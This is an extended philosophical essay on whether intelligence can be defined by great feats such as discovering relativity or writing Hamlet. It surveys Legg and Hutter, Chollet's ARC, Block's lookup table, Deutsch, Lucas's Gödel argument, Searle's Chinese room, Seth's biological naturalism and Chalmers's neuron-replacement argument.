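By this measure, a single feat adds almost nothing to a system's score. Legg and Hutter give the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. If describing chess took 1,000 bits, perfect play would add at most 2^(−1000) to Deep Blue's score, which is a decimal point followed by about 300 zeros before the first nonzero digit. Deep Blue can do nothing else, so the rest of its score is negligible. A very basic learner that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards, and usually repeats the best one, would score higher because it gains a little in very many environments. A machine that could only derive relativity would also score close to zero. A simulated Einstein would score higher, but only because he could also learn to do many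 other things, such as play card games and find his way around a town.

Legg and Hutter also separate intelligence from success on any one occasion. They imagine a man who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each. Anyone who says yes gets the money, so by the thirteenth note the intelligent answer is clearly yes. But this time the man shoots anyone who says yes. A less intelligent person who had missed the pattern might say no and live. A single great discovery could likewise owe something to luck, and only performance across many problems would show how much.

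Nobody can calculate the measure exactly, because no program can find the shortest description of every environment. The simplest environments also dominate the sum, and Legg and Hutter admit that humans might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms, since much of the human brain is specialised for processing sensory information. A definition that could rank a simple algorithm above Einstein differs greatly from what most people mean by intelligence. It also doesn't define intelligence by mechanism. Legg and Hutter call their approach "unabashedly functional" and do not consider how an agent gets its results, so their definition is closer to the feat definition than Pinker's is.

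### Efficiency at acquiring skills

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) comes closer to Pinker's demand by asking what a system started with and how much it had to learn. He argues that developers can "buy" skill at any given task by building in knowledge or supplying unlimited practice. For example, OpenAI trained a program called Five on 45,000 years' worth of the video game *Dota 2*. It beat top players, but within days of its public release, weaker players had found reliable ways to beat it. It had also only played a version restricted to 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

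For Chollet, intelligence is the process that produces skills, and a skill is only its output. If an engineer solves a puzzle and writes the solution down as a program, the program is no more intelligent than the ink and paper of a mathematical proof. He therefore measures how efficiently a system turns what it knows and experiences into new skills. Leaving out the averaging and weighting, each task contributes:

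skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Priors are the share of the solution the system already contained before training. Experience is the relevant new information it took in during training, measured on the same scale. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution found in neither the system's starting knowledge nor the simplest program that does perfectly on the training examples. Chollet then averages over a chosen range of tasks, giving more weight to those people value.

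Suppose two learners reach the same skill at a task that is equally difficult for both. Each began with a tenth of the solution, but the first needed training worth another tenth and the second needed training worth four tenths. Their totals are 0.2 and 0.5, so the first learner's score is two and a half times as high. Legg and Hutter would score them only on the rewards they gained. They think it would be odd to judge intelligence by the resources used, since a rat with human abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. But learning speed still affects their score, because a slow learner misses rewards along the way.

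Chollet concludes that "there is no task X such that skill at X demonstrates intelligence", unless X is the task of learning many new skills. He makes an exception for people. No one is born knowing chess, so a human champion must have learned it with a general ability that could also have been used to learn many other things. By the same reasoning, relativity is good evidence of Einstein's intelligence but would be weaker evidence of a machine's. If a model had read about the theory, stating it would add almost nothing to the model's score on Chollet's measure. Even if the model's training text ended in 1904, its score would depend on how much relevant physics it had needed and how well it learned everything else.

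To test for this kind of intelligence, Chollet made 1,000 puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. Each puzzle gives about three examples of a coloured grid turning into another, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles assume only knowledge that he believes people are born with, such as that objects do not suddenly vanish. By Chollet's standard, a high score shows intelligence only to the extent that it did not come from developers training the system on similar puzzles.

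*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that this approach may measure aptitude for one kind of puzzle instead of general intelligence. The warning applies more to ARC than to the formula, which works for any range of tasks. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) questions the formula itself. The paper accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence consists only of that. A scholar who learns slowly but eventually understands a subject better than anyone else would strike most people as highly intelligent.

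### Whether human intelligence is general

Legg and Hutter wanted a single scale for measuring the intelligence of every possible agent. Chollet rejects that aim because he thinks human intelligence is specialised. He compares it to physical fitness, since a fit person can run, swim and climb but would not survive on Venus or at the bottom of the sea. Similarly, people are very good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but when researchers asked for the longest route, people did worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point.

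In December 2025, Yann LeCun, who was about to leave his post as Meta's head of AI, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, argued publicly about this question. LeCun had said that there was "no such thing as general intelligence". According to Benzinga's *Elon Musk Backs Demis Hassabis In Dispute With Meta's Yann LeCun*, Hassabis answered that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis said that any real system has to specialise to some degree, but that with enough time, memory and data, a brain could in theory learn anything that a computer can compute. He pointed out that people invented chess and modern science with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

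LeCun called the disagreement largely a matter of words, and objected to using "general" to mean "human-level". He granted that the brain could in theory carry out any computation, but said it would be hopelessly inefficient at most of them. He added that it can represent only a vanishingly small fraction of all possible functions, meaning rules that assign an output to every input. The number of possible functions supports this, since even ten yes-or-no inputs allow 2¹⁰²⁴, or about 10³⁰⁸, different rules for giving a yes-or-no answer. But nearly all of these rules are patternless lists of answers that nobody would want to learn, so failing to represent them is not much of a limitation. Hassabis's claim about what a brain could do in theory also does little to resolve the disagreement, since an ordinary laptop could compute anything computable given unlimited time and memory.

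LeCun developed his side of the argument in the February 2026 paper he wrote with Goldfeder and colleagues. In a passage quoted in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence"*, they write that the chess champion Magnus Carlsen "is not objectively good at chess", only good by human standards. Computers play far better. Goldfeder and colleagues think people feel that their intelligence is general only because they cannot see their own blind spots. Instead of AGI, they propose aiming for systems that can learn to outdo humans at anything important that humans do, and can also handle tasks that humans cannot. They would judge such systems by how quickly they adapt to new tasks.

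If the same holds for physics, then relativity counts as a feat only because humans found it so hard. The feat definition would then measure how much better someone is than other humans at problems that humans chose. It would still have some use, since people are mostly interested in problems that matter to people.

LeCun has since argued that current language models are not intelligent at all. In The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* (2026), he paraphrases the psychologist Jean Piaget: "Intelligence is not what you know, it's what you do when you don't know." Einstein's 1905 work meets that standard about as well as anything could, because nobody could have taught him the answer. In the same article, Oriol Vinyals, who helps lead Google's Gemini models, says that seven years earlier he would probably have called today's models AGI. He thinks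 they still can't learn from experience or make real breakthroughs.

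## Whether it matters how the achievement was produced

LeCun's paraphrase of Piaget excludes looking up the answer, since someone who found relativity in a textbook would already know what to do. Many people would add a similar condition to the feat definition, so that the equations of general relativity or the text of *Hamlet* show intelligence only if they were produced in the right way. It is hard to say which ways are wrong without also deciding what a thinker has to be made of.

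### Chance, recall and search

Chance is the easiest explanation to rule out. A monkey typing at random on a keyboard with 26 letters and a space bar has one chance in 27 of hitting any particular key. The phrase "to be or not to be" takes 18 keystrokes, so the odds of typing it on the first try are one in 27¹⁸, or about one in 6 × 10²⁵. A program making a billion random attempts a second would need nearly two billion years, on average, to produce the phrase once. For the whole of *Hamlet*, roughly 30,000 words, the odds are one in a number more than 200,000 digits long.

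If a monkey happened to type "to be or not to be", it would be no more likely than before to continue with "that is the question". One lucky result does not show the ability that the definition requires. The philosopher Ned Block similarly notes in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that a machine could pass a Turing test by accident without being disposed to pass it.

Recall is harder to exclude, because a system that has stored an answer can produce it every time. Block gives the example of Jones, who plays chess against two grandmasters at once, playing black against one and white against the other. He copies each grandmaster's moves on the other board, so the grandmasters are playing each other. Jones will either beat one and lose to the other or draw with both, which is a very good result for someone who may know only how the pieces move. Block concludes that a performance is misleading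 evidence of intelligence to the extent that it echoes someone else's.

A program could also try every possible answer and use a checker to find the right one. This works in principle for mathematics, because a computer can check each step of a formal proof. A program that checked every string of symbols would eventually find a proof of any provable theorem, though the number of strings grows exponentially with their length.

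The difficulty of the search depends on how much information the checker gives. If it only accepts or rejects the complete phrase, the monkey still has 6 × 10²⁵ possibilities to search. If it marks each correct letter and the monkey keeps those letters, the monkey needs at most 486 tries, 27 for each of the 18 positions. But a checker like that must already contain the phrase, so the monkey is only copying it slowly. In physics, observations can test a theory even if nobody knows the right one, but there is no such test for a great new play.

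### Block's table

Block's best-known example combines recall with an ability to answer anything. His target is a definition of intelligence based on conversation, and his argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone types.
2. People can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour.
3. A large and clever team with enough time could therefore list all the conversations in which one party always replies sensibly. To keep the replies consistent, the team might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.
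4. A simple machine stores this list. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the judge's next remark, the machine looks for conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on.
5. The machine can reply sensibly to anything for an hour, so it is intelligent according to the definition.
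6. But it does nothing except look up what its programmers wrote. Block says that it has "the intelligence of a toaster".
7. So the capacity to reply sensibly is not enough for intelligence, which depends partly on how a system produces its replies.

Block calls this conclusion psychologism. His argument excludes some mechanisms without requiring any particular one, and it doesn't depend on what a system is made of. He imagines Martians who trade with us, contribute to our journals and make films we enjoy, but whose minds process information quite differently. He says that denying their intelligence for that reason would be crude chauvinism.

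The obvious reply is that nobody could build the machine. Block considers an estimate that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences. An hour's conversation might contain 100 of them, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, whereas the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. He also describes a smaller version that stores just one reply to each remark, so that only the judge's 50 sentences vary, but this still leaves 10⁷⁵⁰ conversations.

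Block answers that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, McDermott (2013) reports Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot's response that the table's size makes Block's argument irrelevant unless Turing meant his test as a definition, and they think he did not. By the same reasoning, a table too large to build is a problem for defining intelligence as the ability to come up with relativity, but not for using that feat to test real machines.

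McDermott, a computer scientist, questions whether the table would be as stupid as it looks. To pass, it would have to store the timing of each keystroke as well as the words, since a person would presumably take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702. He also points out that people wouldn't have to write the entries. If scientists had a working computer model of a human mind, another program could automatically convert it into a table. McDermott argues that anyone who would call the model intelligent can't simply dismiss the table, which might be the same program in a faster form. But to fill in the table, the conversion program would have to compute the model's replies in every possible conversation. All the thinking would then have happened before the judge typed anything, so the table might be only a recording of it.

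*Behaviorism and psychologism* rejects Block's conclusion on different grounds, attributing the machine's lack of intelligence to its linguistic behaviour rather than its internal processes. For example, unlike a person, the machine has nothing to say once the hour is up. Block answers a similar objection by pointing out that people have limits too, since nobody could pass a Turing test that lasted 500 years. But a person's limit is not caused by running out of prepared answers.

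The table is also a weaker objection to the feat definition than to a definition based on conversation. Programmers can write sensible small talk because they already know how, but they could not deliberately store the solution to an unsolved physics problem without solving it first. If a machine's answer was new to everyone, the machine cannot have been recalling what a person had worked out, although it might still have found the answer by chance or search.

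Block also doubts the intelligence of a machine that simulates a person by calculating the path of every particle in the person's body. It would behave like a philosopher, he says, but would only be calculating paths. He describes another version that simulates neurons, much like Aaronson's simulated Einstein. Block offers this doubt as an opinion, and it is less convincing than his verdict on the lookup table, because the simulated Einstein could solve problems that none of its programmers had thought about, so its discoveries would not just repeat theirs. The remaining doubt is closer to the philosopher John Searle's, that a program might follow rules without understanding anything.

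### Deutsch on creating explanations

Ruling out some ways of producing a feat leaves open which ways count. The physicist David Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, reserves the word "thinking" for processes that can create explanations. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he says people create knowledge by guessing at explanations and then criticising their guesses. He thinks even learning to make a fire by copying someone takes such guesses, because the learner has to work out why the other person is cutting a groove in the wood and gathering dry kindling. A procedure that only adjusts the probabilities of existing guesses would never produce a new one.

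A chess program does not think in this sense. Deutsch says that chess programs have improved since Turing's 1948 design by searching more and more narrowly for moves that lead to a fixed goal, checkmate or at least a draw. A general intelligence could learn to win at chess, but it could also refuse to play, choose the most interesting move over the winning one, or invent a new game.

In Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, Deutsch gave a practical reason for wanting this freedom. In 1900, nobody looking for a way to generate unlimited electricity would have expected the answer to involve uranium. A machine built then without the ability to think about uranium would never have invented nuclear power. Pinker accepted that a machine might need unrestricted knowledge but asked why it would also need unrestricted goals. Deutsch replied that it would have to choose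 between steam, electrochemistry and sunlight, and that it would eventually get stuck unless it could revise the values behind its choices. This does not fully answer Pinker, because a chemist looking for a cure may change methods many times without giving up that goal.

Deutsch thinks general intelligence depends on the program, whatever physical system runs it. He argues that a universal computer can carry out any computation that a physical object can, so some program must exist that would make such a computer a general intelligence. He doesn't think programmers can write that program by training towards a set target, because a general intelligence has "no fixed, testable criterion" for a successful output. He still expects people to recognize a general intelligence when they see one.

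Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, offered Deutsch an example on 24 September 2025. Altman was at the publisher Axel Springer's headquarters in Berlin, and Deutsch joined live from Oxford, according to TelecomLive's *'Would that be enough to convince you'*. Altman imagined a future model, GPT-8, that had solved quantum gravity, the problem of fitting gravity together with quantum physics. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI* quotes him as saying that the model could also tell the story of how it found the answer and why it chose the problem. Altman asked whether this would show general intelligence, and Deutsch replied, "I think it would, yes," according to SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*.

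The story matters more to Deutsch than Altman's example might suggest. In The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he says we know people are general intelligences "by telling their story", and that thinking consists mainly of choosing motivations. But Deutsch accepted Altman's example even though Altman had stipulated that GPT-8 would still look like an ordinary language model. He therefore allowed that people could recognise the right kind of thinking from its results, without first understanding the mechanism.

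Windows Central makes the familiar objection that one feat would not show breadth. SlashGear goes too far in treating general intelligence as the point at which a machine becomes conscious, since Altman's example doesn't concern experiences. Deutsch told Pinker that he believes a general intelligence would have experiences, but Pinker answered that a machine might solve problems in general and still feel nothing.

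### Patel's objection

Deutsch sets a lower standard than producing a theory like relativity. He says in Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *David Deutsch* that telling a scary story around a campfire is the same kind of creative activity as forming an explanation. If so, Shakespeare and Einstein used the same ability, and nearly everyone has it. Ernest Davis, by contrast, doubted that even Austen and Ramanujan shared a special talent.

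Patel objected that 21 to 24 percent of Americans scored at the lowest level in a national survey of adult literacy, meaning they could not do tasks such as adding up a bank deposit slip. He asked whether such people could have created the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch answered that brain damage limits some people, but a group as large as 24 percent must differ in its "software", meaning knowledge, culture and wishes. He compared them to a friend who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn. He said his own relatives had quickly learned languages they never expected to speak because they were forced to emigrate.

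Patel objected that identical twins raised in different families still have similar IQ scores, which suggests an inherited difference in ability. Deutsch replied that parents might be unknowingly responding to some trait that the twins share and researchers have not measured. He could not say what the trait was, which makes his explanation hard to test.

Even if Deutsch is right, he has changed the standard from what people can do now to what they could do with different knowledge and wishes, and the same standard should then apply to machines. But by his own argument, an office computer running a spreadsheet could become a general intelligence if someone gave it the right program, and nobody calls it intelligent for that reason. Deutsch therefore has to hold that people who can't add up a deposit slip already have a program that can learn to do it. Their ability to talk and tell stories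 is some evidence that they do.

### Wolf on asking new questions

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, also thinks that great scientists differ from good problem-solvers in the questions they ask. In his March 2025 essay *The Einstein AI model*, he describes himself as a straight-A student who could predict exam questions but turned out to be a mediocre researcher. He argues that Einstein was more than a better version of such a student, because Einstein was willing to assume that light has the same speed for every observer, against common sense and what he had learned. Wolf feared that current methods would produce "yes-men on servers" rather than scientists like Einstein.

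Wolf applied this to Move 37, a 2016 move by the Go program AlphaGo that astonished expert players. He called it a straight-A answer to a question set by the rules of Go. He said the equivalent of Einstein's achievement would be to invent a game as good as Go. Fortune (2025) reports that he was still making this comparison in June. He also expected AI to produce a mathematical proof more elegant than those of the best mathematicians, but said this would not be enough either.

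Relativity does not fit Wolf's account perfectly. The conflict between Newton's mechanics and Maxwell's equations was well known before 1905, and Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré had already worked on it. Einstein was at least as bold in his answer as in his question. Altman's example also involves a well-known question. Quantum gravity is among the most famous unsolved problems in physics, so a model would show little originality by choosing it.

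### Adding conditions to the definition

These cases suggest four conditions that someone could add to the feat definition: success on new cases, limited resources, an explanation, and choice of problem.

An examiner can test whether a program succeeds on new cases by looking only at its behaviour. If a program produces the equations of relativity, the examiner can change one of the assumptions and ask what follows. A program that got the equations by luck or from a textbook would probably fail. Wolf proposes a harder test, which uses a discovery too recent to be in a model's training data and checks whether the model starts to generate the right questions.

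A limit on resources would exclude Block's table and most brute-force search. A table of the products of all pairs of ten-digit numbers would need nearly 10²⁰ entries, but a program of a few lines can multiply any pair. McDermott reports that David Dowe and Alan Hájek would require a program that passes the Turing test to be of reasonable size, so that it has to compress what it knows about the world. Block thinks that any such limit concedes his main point, because it is a condition on internal processing. He is right that the definition would no longer be purely functional, but an examiner can measure memory, time and electricity without knowing how the system works. The limit must be generous, because one set at the brain's 20 watts or so would exclude data centres just for being made of chips.

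A definition could require a system to explain its theory or to explain how it found the theory. Physicists can question a system about its theory and try to use what it tells them, as they would with a colleague. Its account of how it found the theory needs other evidence, because a language model can write a convincing history of a discovery whether or not the history is true. People are unreliable too, and Einstein gave conflicting accounts of how much a famous experiment on the speed of light had influenced him. For his work on gravity, historians can compare his recollections with a notebook from 1912 and 1913, in which he came close to the right equations and rejected them. A machine's logs could be used to check its account in the same way. No comparable record survives for Shakespeare, so if the definition required one, it would be unclear whether *Hamlet* counted.

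Choice of problem is the hardest to check. Developers could leave a system running without instructions and see what it worked on, but they might have trained it to choose certain problems. Deutsch sees a similar paradox in testing for disobedience, since a pupil who skipped the test would presumably deserve extra credit. A great work may not need an original problem anyway, since *Hamlet* retells an old story that another playwright had already staged. Behaviour can show that a system sets itself new goals and gives up old ones, but not that the goals are its own. People's goals have outside causes too. Einstein traced his curiosity about nature to a compass his father showed him when he was four or five.

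## Whether it matters what the mind is made of

A machine could in principle succeed on new cases, stay within a limit on resources, explain its theory and choose its own problems. Some people would still refuse to call it intelligent because it is a computer or is not alive.

Some of these people think that there are feats no computer can perform. If they are right, the feat definition will never apply to computers. A computer could prove them wrong by performing one of those feats. Others accept that a computer might write a great play, but deny that it would understand the play or feel anything while writing it. Their view conflicts with the feat definition only if "intelligence" includes understanding or experience. No play, however good, would settle whether the computer had either. Functionalists disagree with both groups. They think the right organisation would produce understanding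 and experience in any material, which goes well beyond the feat definition's claim about intelligence.

### The argument from Gödel's theorem

The best-known argument that people can do something no computer can comes from mathematical logic. A formal system consists of some starting assumptions and some rules for deriving formulas from them. It is consistent if it never proves both a formula and its negation. In 1931, Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system strong enough for simple arithmetic leaves some truths about numbers unproved. The philosopher Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, concluded that the mind is not a machine. His argument runs as follows:

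1. A machine applies definite rules to definite starting assumptions, so whatever it can establish about numbers is a theorem of some formal system.
2. For any such system, a logician can write a formula G that amounts to "This formula is unprovable in the system". Gödel managed this by giving every formula a code number, so that statements about formulas become statements about numbers.
3. If the system proved G, it would contradict itself. A consistent system therefore cannot prove G.
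4. But that is what G states, so G is true. A person who follows the reasoning can see this, although the machine cannot prove it.
5. An engineer can add G to the machine's assumptions, but the result is a different machine with an unprovable formula of its own.
6. So no machine can do everything that a mind can do.

Alan Turing (1950) had already replied to arguments of this kind. He pointed out that people often give wrong answers too, and that outwitting one machine doesn't mean outwitting them all, since another may be cleverer. Lucas answered that he was asking only whether minds and machines are the same, not whether minds are better. On his argument, one thing that a mind can do and a given machine cannot, however trivial, is enough to show that the two differ.

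The standard objection is that Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true *if* the system is consistent, and the machine can usually prove that conditional statement too. But the machine cannot prove its own consistency, as Gödel showed in a second theorem. So a person outdoes the machine only by knowing that the machine is consistent. If the machine is supposed to model the person's own mind, the person has to know that their own mind is consistent.

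Even great logicians can be wrong about this. In 1902, Bertrand Russell wrote to Gottlob Frege about a contradiction in Frege's system for deriving arithmetic from logic, while the second volume of the work was at the printer. Russell had considered the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. If this set is a member of itself, then it isn't, and if it isn't, then it is.

Lucas reported that the philosopher Hilary Putnam had suggested people are machines, but inconsistent ones. Lucas replied that an inconsistent system can prove anything, because every formula follows from a contradiction, whereas people don't assert everything. People give up contradictions when they notice them, and Lucas called people "not so much inconsistent as fallible". He also thought that people could reasonably assert their own consistency on informal grounds, without a proof.

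But people can want to be consistent without knowing whether they are. Frege presumably wanted to be, and his system turned out to contain a contradiction. A machine could also assert its own consistency on informal grounds, perhaps because it had worked for years without producing a contradiction. Lucas would say that the rules behind this assertion form a larger system with its own unprovable formula. But to see that the new formula is true, he would need to know that the larger system is consistent, which is the same problem again. *Will AI Succeed?* (Rapaport, 2022) notes that no proof that thinking goes beyond computation has won general acceptance. By contrast, logicians do accept Turing's proof that no program can work out, for every program, whether it will ever stop.

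Roger Penrose took up the argument in 1989. According to *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, he claimed that a machine can never emulate some parts of human thinking and that people need consciousness to tell truth from falsity. He also holds that the brain uses physics no computer can calculate. No experiment has confirmed this view, and Aaronson thinks his own critics must share it.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* explains that if Lucas is right, nobody can build a machine with all the cognitive abilities of a human. That would barely affect the feat definition, because Lucas allowed that engineers could build a machine to simulate any particular piece of mind-like behaviour, just not one that simulates every piece. Discovering relativity and writing *Hamlet* are two such pieces. A machine could do both and fail only at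 proving a formula that matters to no one but logicians.

AI proofs of previously unsolved problems count against the prediction that computers will never do original mathematics. That prediction goes further than Lucas did, and the proofs don't refute him. It is hard to see what performance could, because he accepted that a very complex device might one day get even the Gödel question right, but said that it would then no longer be a machine in his sense. Its builders would have created a mind out of "valves and relays". So he had no objection to the materials, only to the idea that something working by fixed rules could be a mind.

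### Jefferson's sonnet

In *The mind of mechanical man*, Jefferson (1949), a professor of neurosurgery at Manchester, would not accept that a machine equalled a brain until it could write a sonnet or a concerto because of "thoughts and emotions felt", and not by arranging symbols at random. The machine would also have to know that it had written the work. Jefferson thought it would be easy to make a machine signal pleasure or grief, but that no mechanism could feel them.

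A machine can write that it is the author of a poem without knowing it. *Clockwork Automata, Artificial Intelligence, and Why the Body of the Author Matters* (Crosthwaite, 2011) describes a damaged brass automaton that a Philadelphia museum received in 1928. The donors believed that the German inventor Johann Maelzel had built it. Once an engineer had repaired it and fitted a pen, it wrote out three poems and signed the last one, in French, "written by Maillardet's automaton". The mechanism had preserved the name of its actual maker, the Swiss watchmaker Henri Maillardet, after its owners had lost it.

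Turing answered Jefferson by proposing to question the machine about its poem, as examiners question students in a viva voce, an oral examination, to find out whether they understand a subject or have learnt it "parrot fashion". In his example, the machine's sonnet begins "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day", the first line of Shakespeare's Sonnet 18. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine replies that it wouldn't scan. "A winter's day" would scan, but the machine says that nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day, and the machine answers that the phrase means a typical winter's day, not a special one. Maillardet's automaton could not have answered any of these questions. Turing doubted that Jefferson would call a machine that could "an easy contrivance".

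Turing also asked how anyone knows that other people think. If the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine, the same is true of a person. To avoid arguing about this continually, people adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks". Turing expected most of those who made Jefferson's objection to drop it when they saw that it also led them to doubt whether other people think.

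Jefferson could have answered that we have better reasons than politeness to believe that other people think. Their brains are much like ours, and they grew up in much the same way. A computer is like us in neither respect, so its behaviour is the only evidence that it thinks. What a creature is made of can therefore be evidence that it has experiences, even if experience doesn't require that material.

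Turing's viva has also become weaker evidence since language models appeared, because their training text probably includes centuries of commentary on Sonnet 18 and Turing's own sample answers. An examiner would now have to ask about a new poem. Good answers would show that the machine could discuss poetry, but not that it had written from felt emotion. Turing did not claim that a viva could show this. He agreed that consciousness is mysterious, but thought he could answer his question about machines without solving the mystery.

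Jefferson's demand is hard to apply even to Shakespeare. None of his letters or diaries survive, and scholars disagree about whether the sonnets express his own feelings. If it turned out that he wrote Sonnet 18 as an exercise, few readers would think less of his intelligence.

### The Chinese room

In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) argued that a program could give every right answer in such an examination and still understand nothing. He imagines that he is locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read. A rulebook in English tells him which symbols to hand out in response to which shapes. He doesn't know that one batch is a story and another is a list of questions about it. The story might be about a man who is served a burnt hamburger and storms out without paying, and a question might ask whether he ate it.

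With good enough rules, Searle's answers would be as good as a native speaker's, but he would not understand a word. Since he does everything a computer running the program would do, he concludes that the computer wouldn't understand the story either. In his terms, a program has syntax (rules for handling symbols) but no semantics (what the symbols mean). Searle means his argument to cover every program, while Block's table of stored replies excludes only one crude kind.

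Searle said that a machine could obviously think, because people are machines that think. He said Martians might also think with brains made of different stuff, and compared this to the question of whether photosynthesis could work without chlorophyll. He denied only that running the right program is enough for understanding, whatever the program runs on.

Many critics reply that Searle is only one part of a larger system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. He answers that he could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Some critics say that his head would then contain two systems, one that understands English and another that understands Chinese. Searle objects that the Chinese system would know only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". But that is what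 he knows about the symbols, and the dispute is about whether the system knows more. Searle therefore seems to assume what he needs to prove, which is the mistake he accuses his critics of making.

Others propose putting the computer inside a robot with a camera, arms and legs, so that its symbols would be connected to real things such as hamburgers. Searle replies that if he sat inside the robot and did the computer's work, the camera would only send him more symbols he couldn't read. This reply is less convincing to someone who thinks words get their meaning from their connections to things, because on that view it doesn't matter what he can see from inside the robot.

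The reply closest to Aaronson's argument involves a program that simulates every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle responds by imagining a man who operates a huge set of water pipes, in which each connection stands for a synapse, the junction between two neurons. When the man turns the right valves, the Chinese answers come out of the pipes. Searle finds it absurd to say that the man and the pipes together understand Chinese. He thinks the pipes copy the pattern of the brain's activity without its power to cause understanding.

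The brain has something like a hundred trillion synapses. Suppose that simulating one second of thought took only one turn of a valve for each synapse. A man who turned one valve a second would need about three million years to finish. People have no experience of anything like this, so their sense that such a system couldn't understand Chinese is weak evidence. The system's size doesn't show that it would understand, either.

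Suppose the pipes simulated Einstein's brain as it was in 1904 and eventually produced special relativity. The man at the valves might know no physics, and the engineers who designed the pipes would not have known the theory. The system as a whole deserves credit for the discovery, if anything there does. By the feat definition, the system would be intelligent. Searle could accept that the pipes had produced a correct theory, but he would deny that anything in the room had understood it. He grants the performance from the start, so his argument counts against the system's intelligence only if intelligence includes understanding.

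### Whether consciousness depends on life

Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, has defended a different limit on computers. In his 2025 article *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, he defines intelligence as what a system can do, and quotes Legg and Hutter's definition with approval. He distinguishes this from consciousness, and thinks a system could in principle have either without the other. He could therefore accept that a computer had matched Einstein and still doubt that it was conscious.

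Seth argues for biological naturalism, the view that only living things are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He allows that life need not be based on carbon. He thinks current methods are unlikely to produce conscious AI, but that it becomes more plausible as AI grows more like a brain or a living thing.

One of his reasons is that the brain may do things that are not computation. A computation depends only on the order of its steps, so an operator could pause a program for a century between two steps and still get the same answer. But a brain depends on precise timing, on chemicals that spread through its tissue and perhaps on electric fields that vary continuously. *Why AI Will Never Be Conscious* adds that neurons interact with the body's metabolism, so a complete simulation of the brain would have to include those interactions too.

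A computer could include a model of metabolism, but the model would not turn food into energy. Whether this matters depends on what consciousness is. A simulated hurricane doesn't get anyone wet, but *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness* points out that a simulated calculator really does add. Rapaport similarly says that a program that composes in the style of Bach really is writing music, whether or not the music is any good. Feats are like addition in this respect, since a theory produced by a simulated Einstein would be a real theory that astronomers could test. Nobody has yet shown whether a simulated mind would also have real experiences.

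Seth also warns that people are biased towards seeing consciousness in AI. They think of language as distinctively human, so when a machine uses it well, they tend to credit the machine with other human qualities. He objects to saying that language models "hallucinate" when they write falsehoods, because the word suggests that they have perceptions. He prefers "confabulate", which in people means making something up without realising it.

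Seth's popular essay on the subject, *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, won a 2025 Berggruen Prize. Some writers covering the subject are more confident than he is. The title of Gardels (2026), *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious*, leaves no room for doubt, whereas Seth writes in his article that he does not intend to show that conscious artefacts are impossible.

The critical essay *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"* calls Seth's article probably the most developed case for the biological view. Kleiner objects in *Defining Biological Naturalism* that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living things. If so, engineers might be able to build them into a machine that is not alive. Another commentary, *Diverse Intelligence*, argues that hybrids of evolved and engineered materials make it very unlikely that anyone can set convincing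 limits on what a conscious being could be made of. Both objections allow that today's computers may lack something essential.

### Replacing neurons one by one

Rapaport quotes a story in which visitors from space impress humans with their mathematics and poetry, but turn out to have "a seething mixture of gases" inside them instead of brains. Like Block's Martians, they would still be intelligent, but people might reasonably wonder whether they felt anything.

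The philosopher David Chalmers argues that the material wouldn't matter to that question either. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995), he defends the principle that any system organised in the same way as a conscious brain, in fine enough detail, has the same experiences. ("Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks.) He asks what would happen if a surgeon replaced a patient's neurons one by one with silicon chips that responded to signals exactly as the neurons did. The patient's behaviour would never change, because every chip would pass on the same signals as the neuron it replaced.

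Suppose the patient felt nothing once the whole brain was silicon. Their experience must then have either vanished all at once or faded gradually. It could have vanished all at once only if replacing a single neuron ended it, which is hard to believe. If it faded, then partway through the patient would see colours only faintly, yet sincerely insist that they were as bright as ever. The patient would reason normally about everything else but be badly wrong about their own experience. Chalmers finds this very implausible and concludes that the silicon brain would be conscious.

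The chips might instead produce a different experience, such as blue where the neurons had produced red. To argue against this, Chalmers imagines a silicon copy of part of the brain, with a switch that puts either the neurons or the copy in charge. Each time someone flipped the switch, the patient's experience would change between red and blue. But the patient couldn't notice or remark on the change, because the signals in the rest of the brain would stay the same. Chalmers thinks this is also very implausible.

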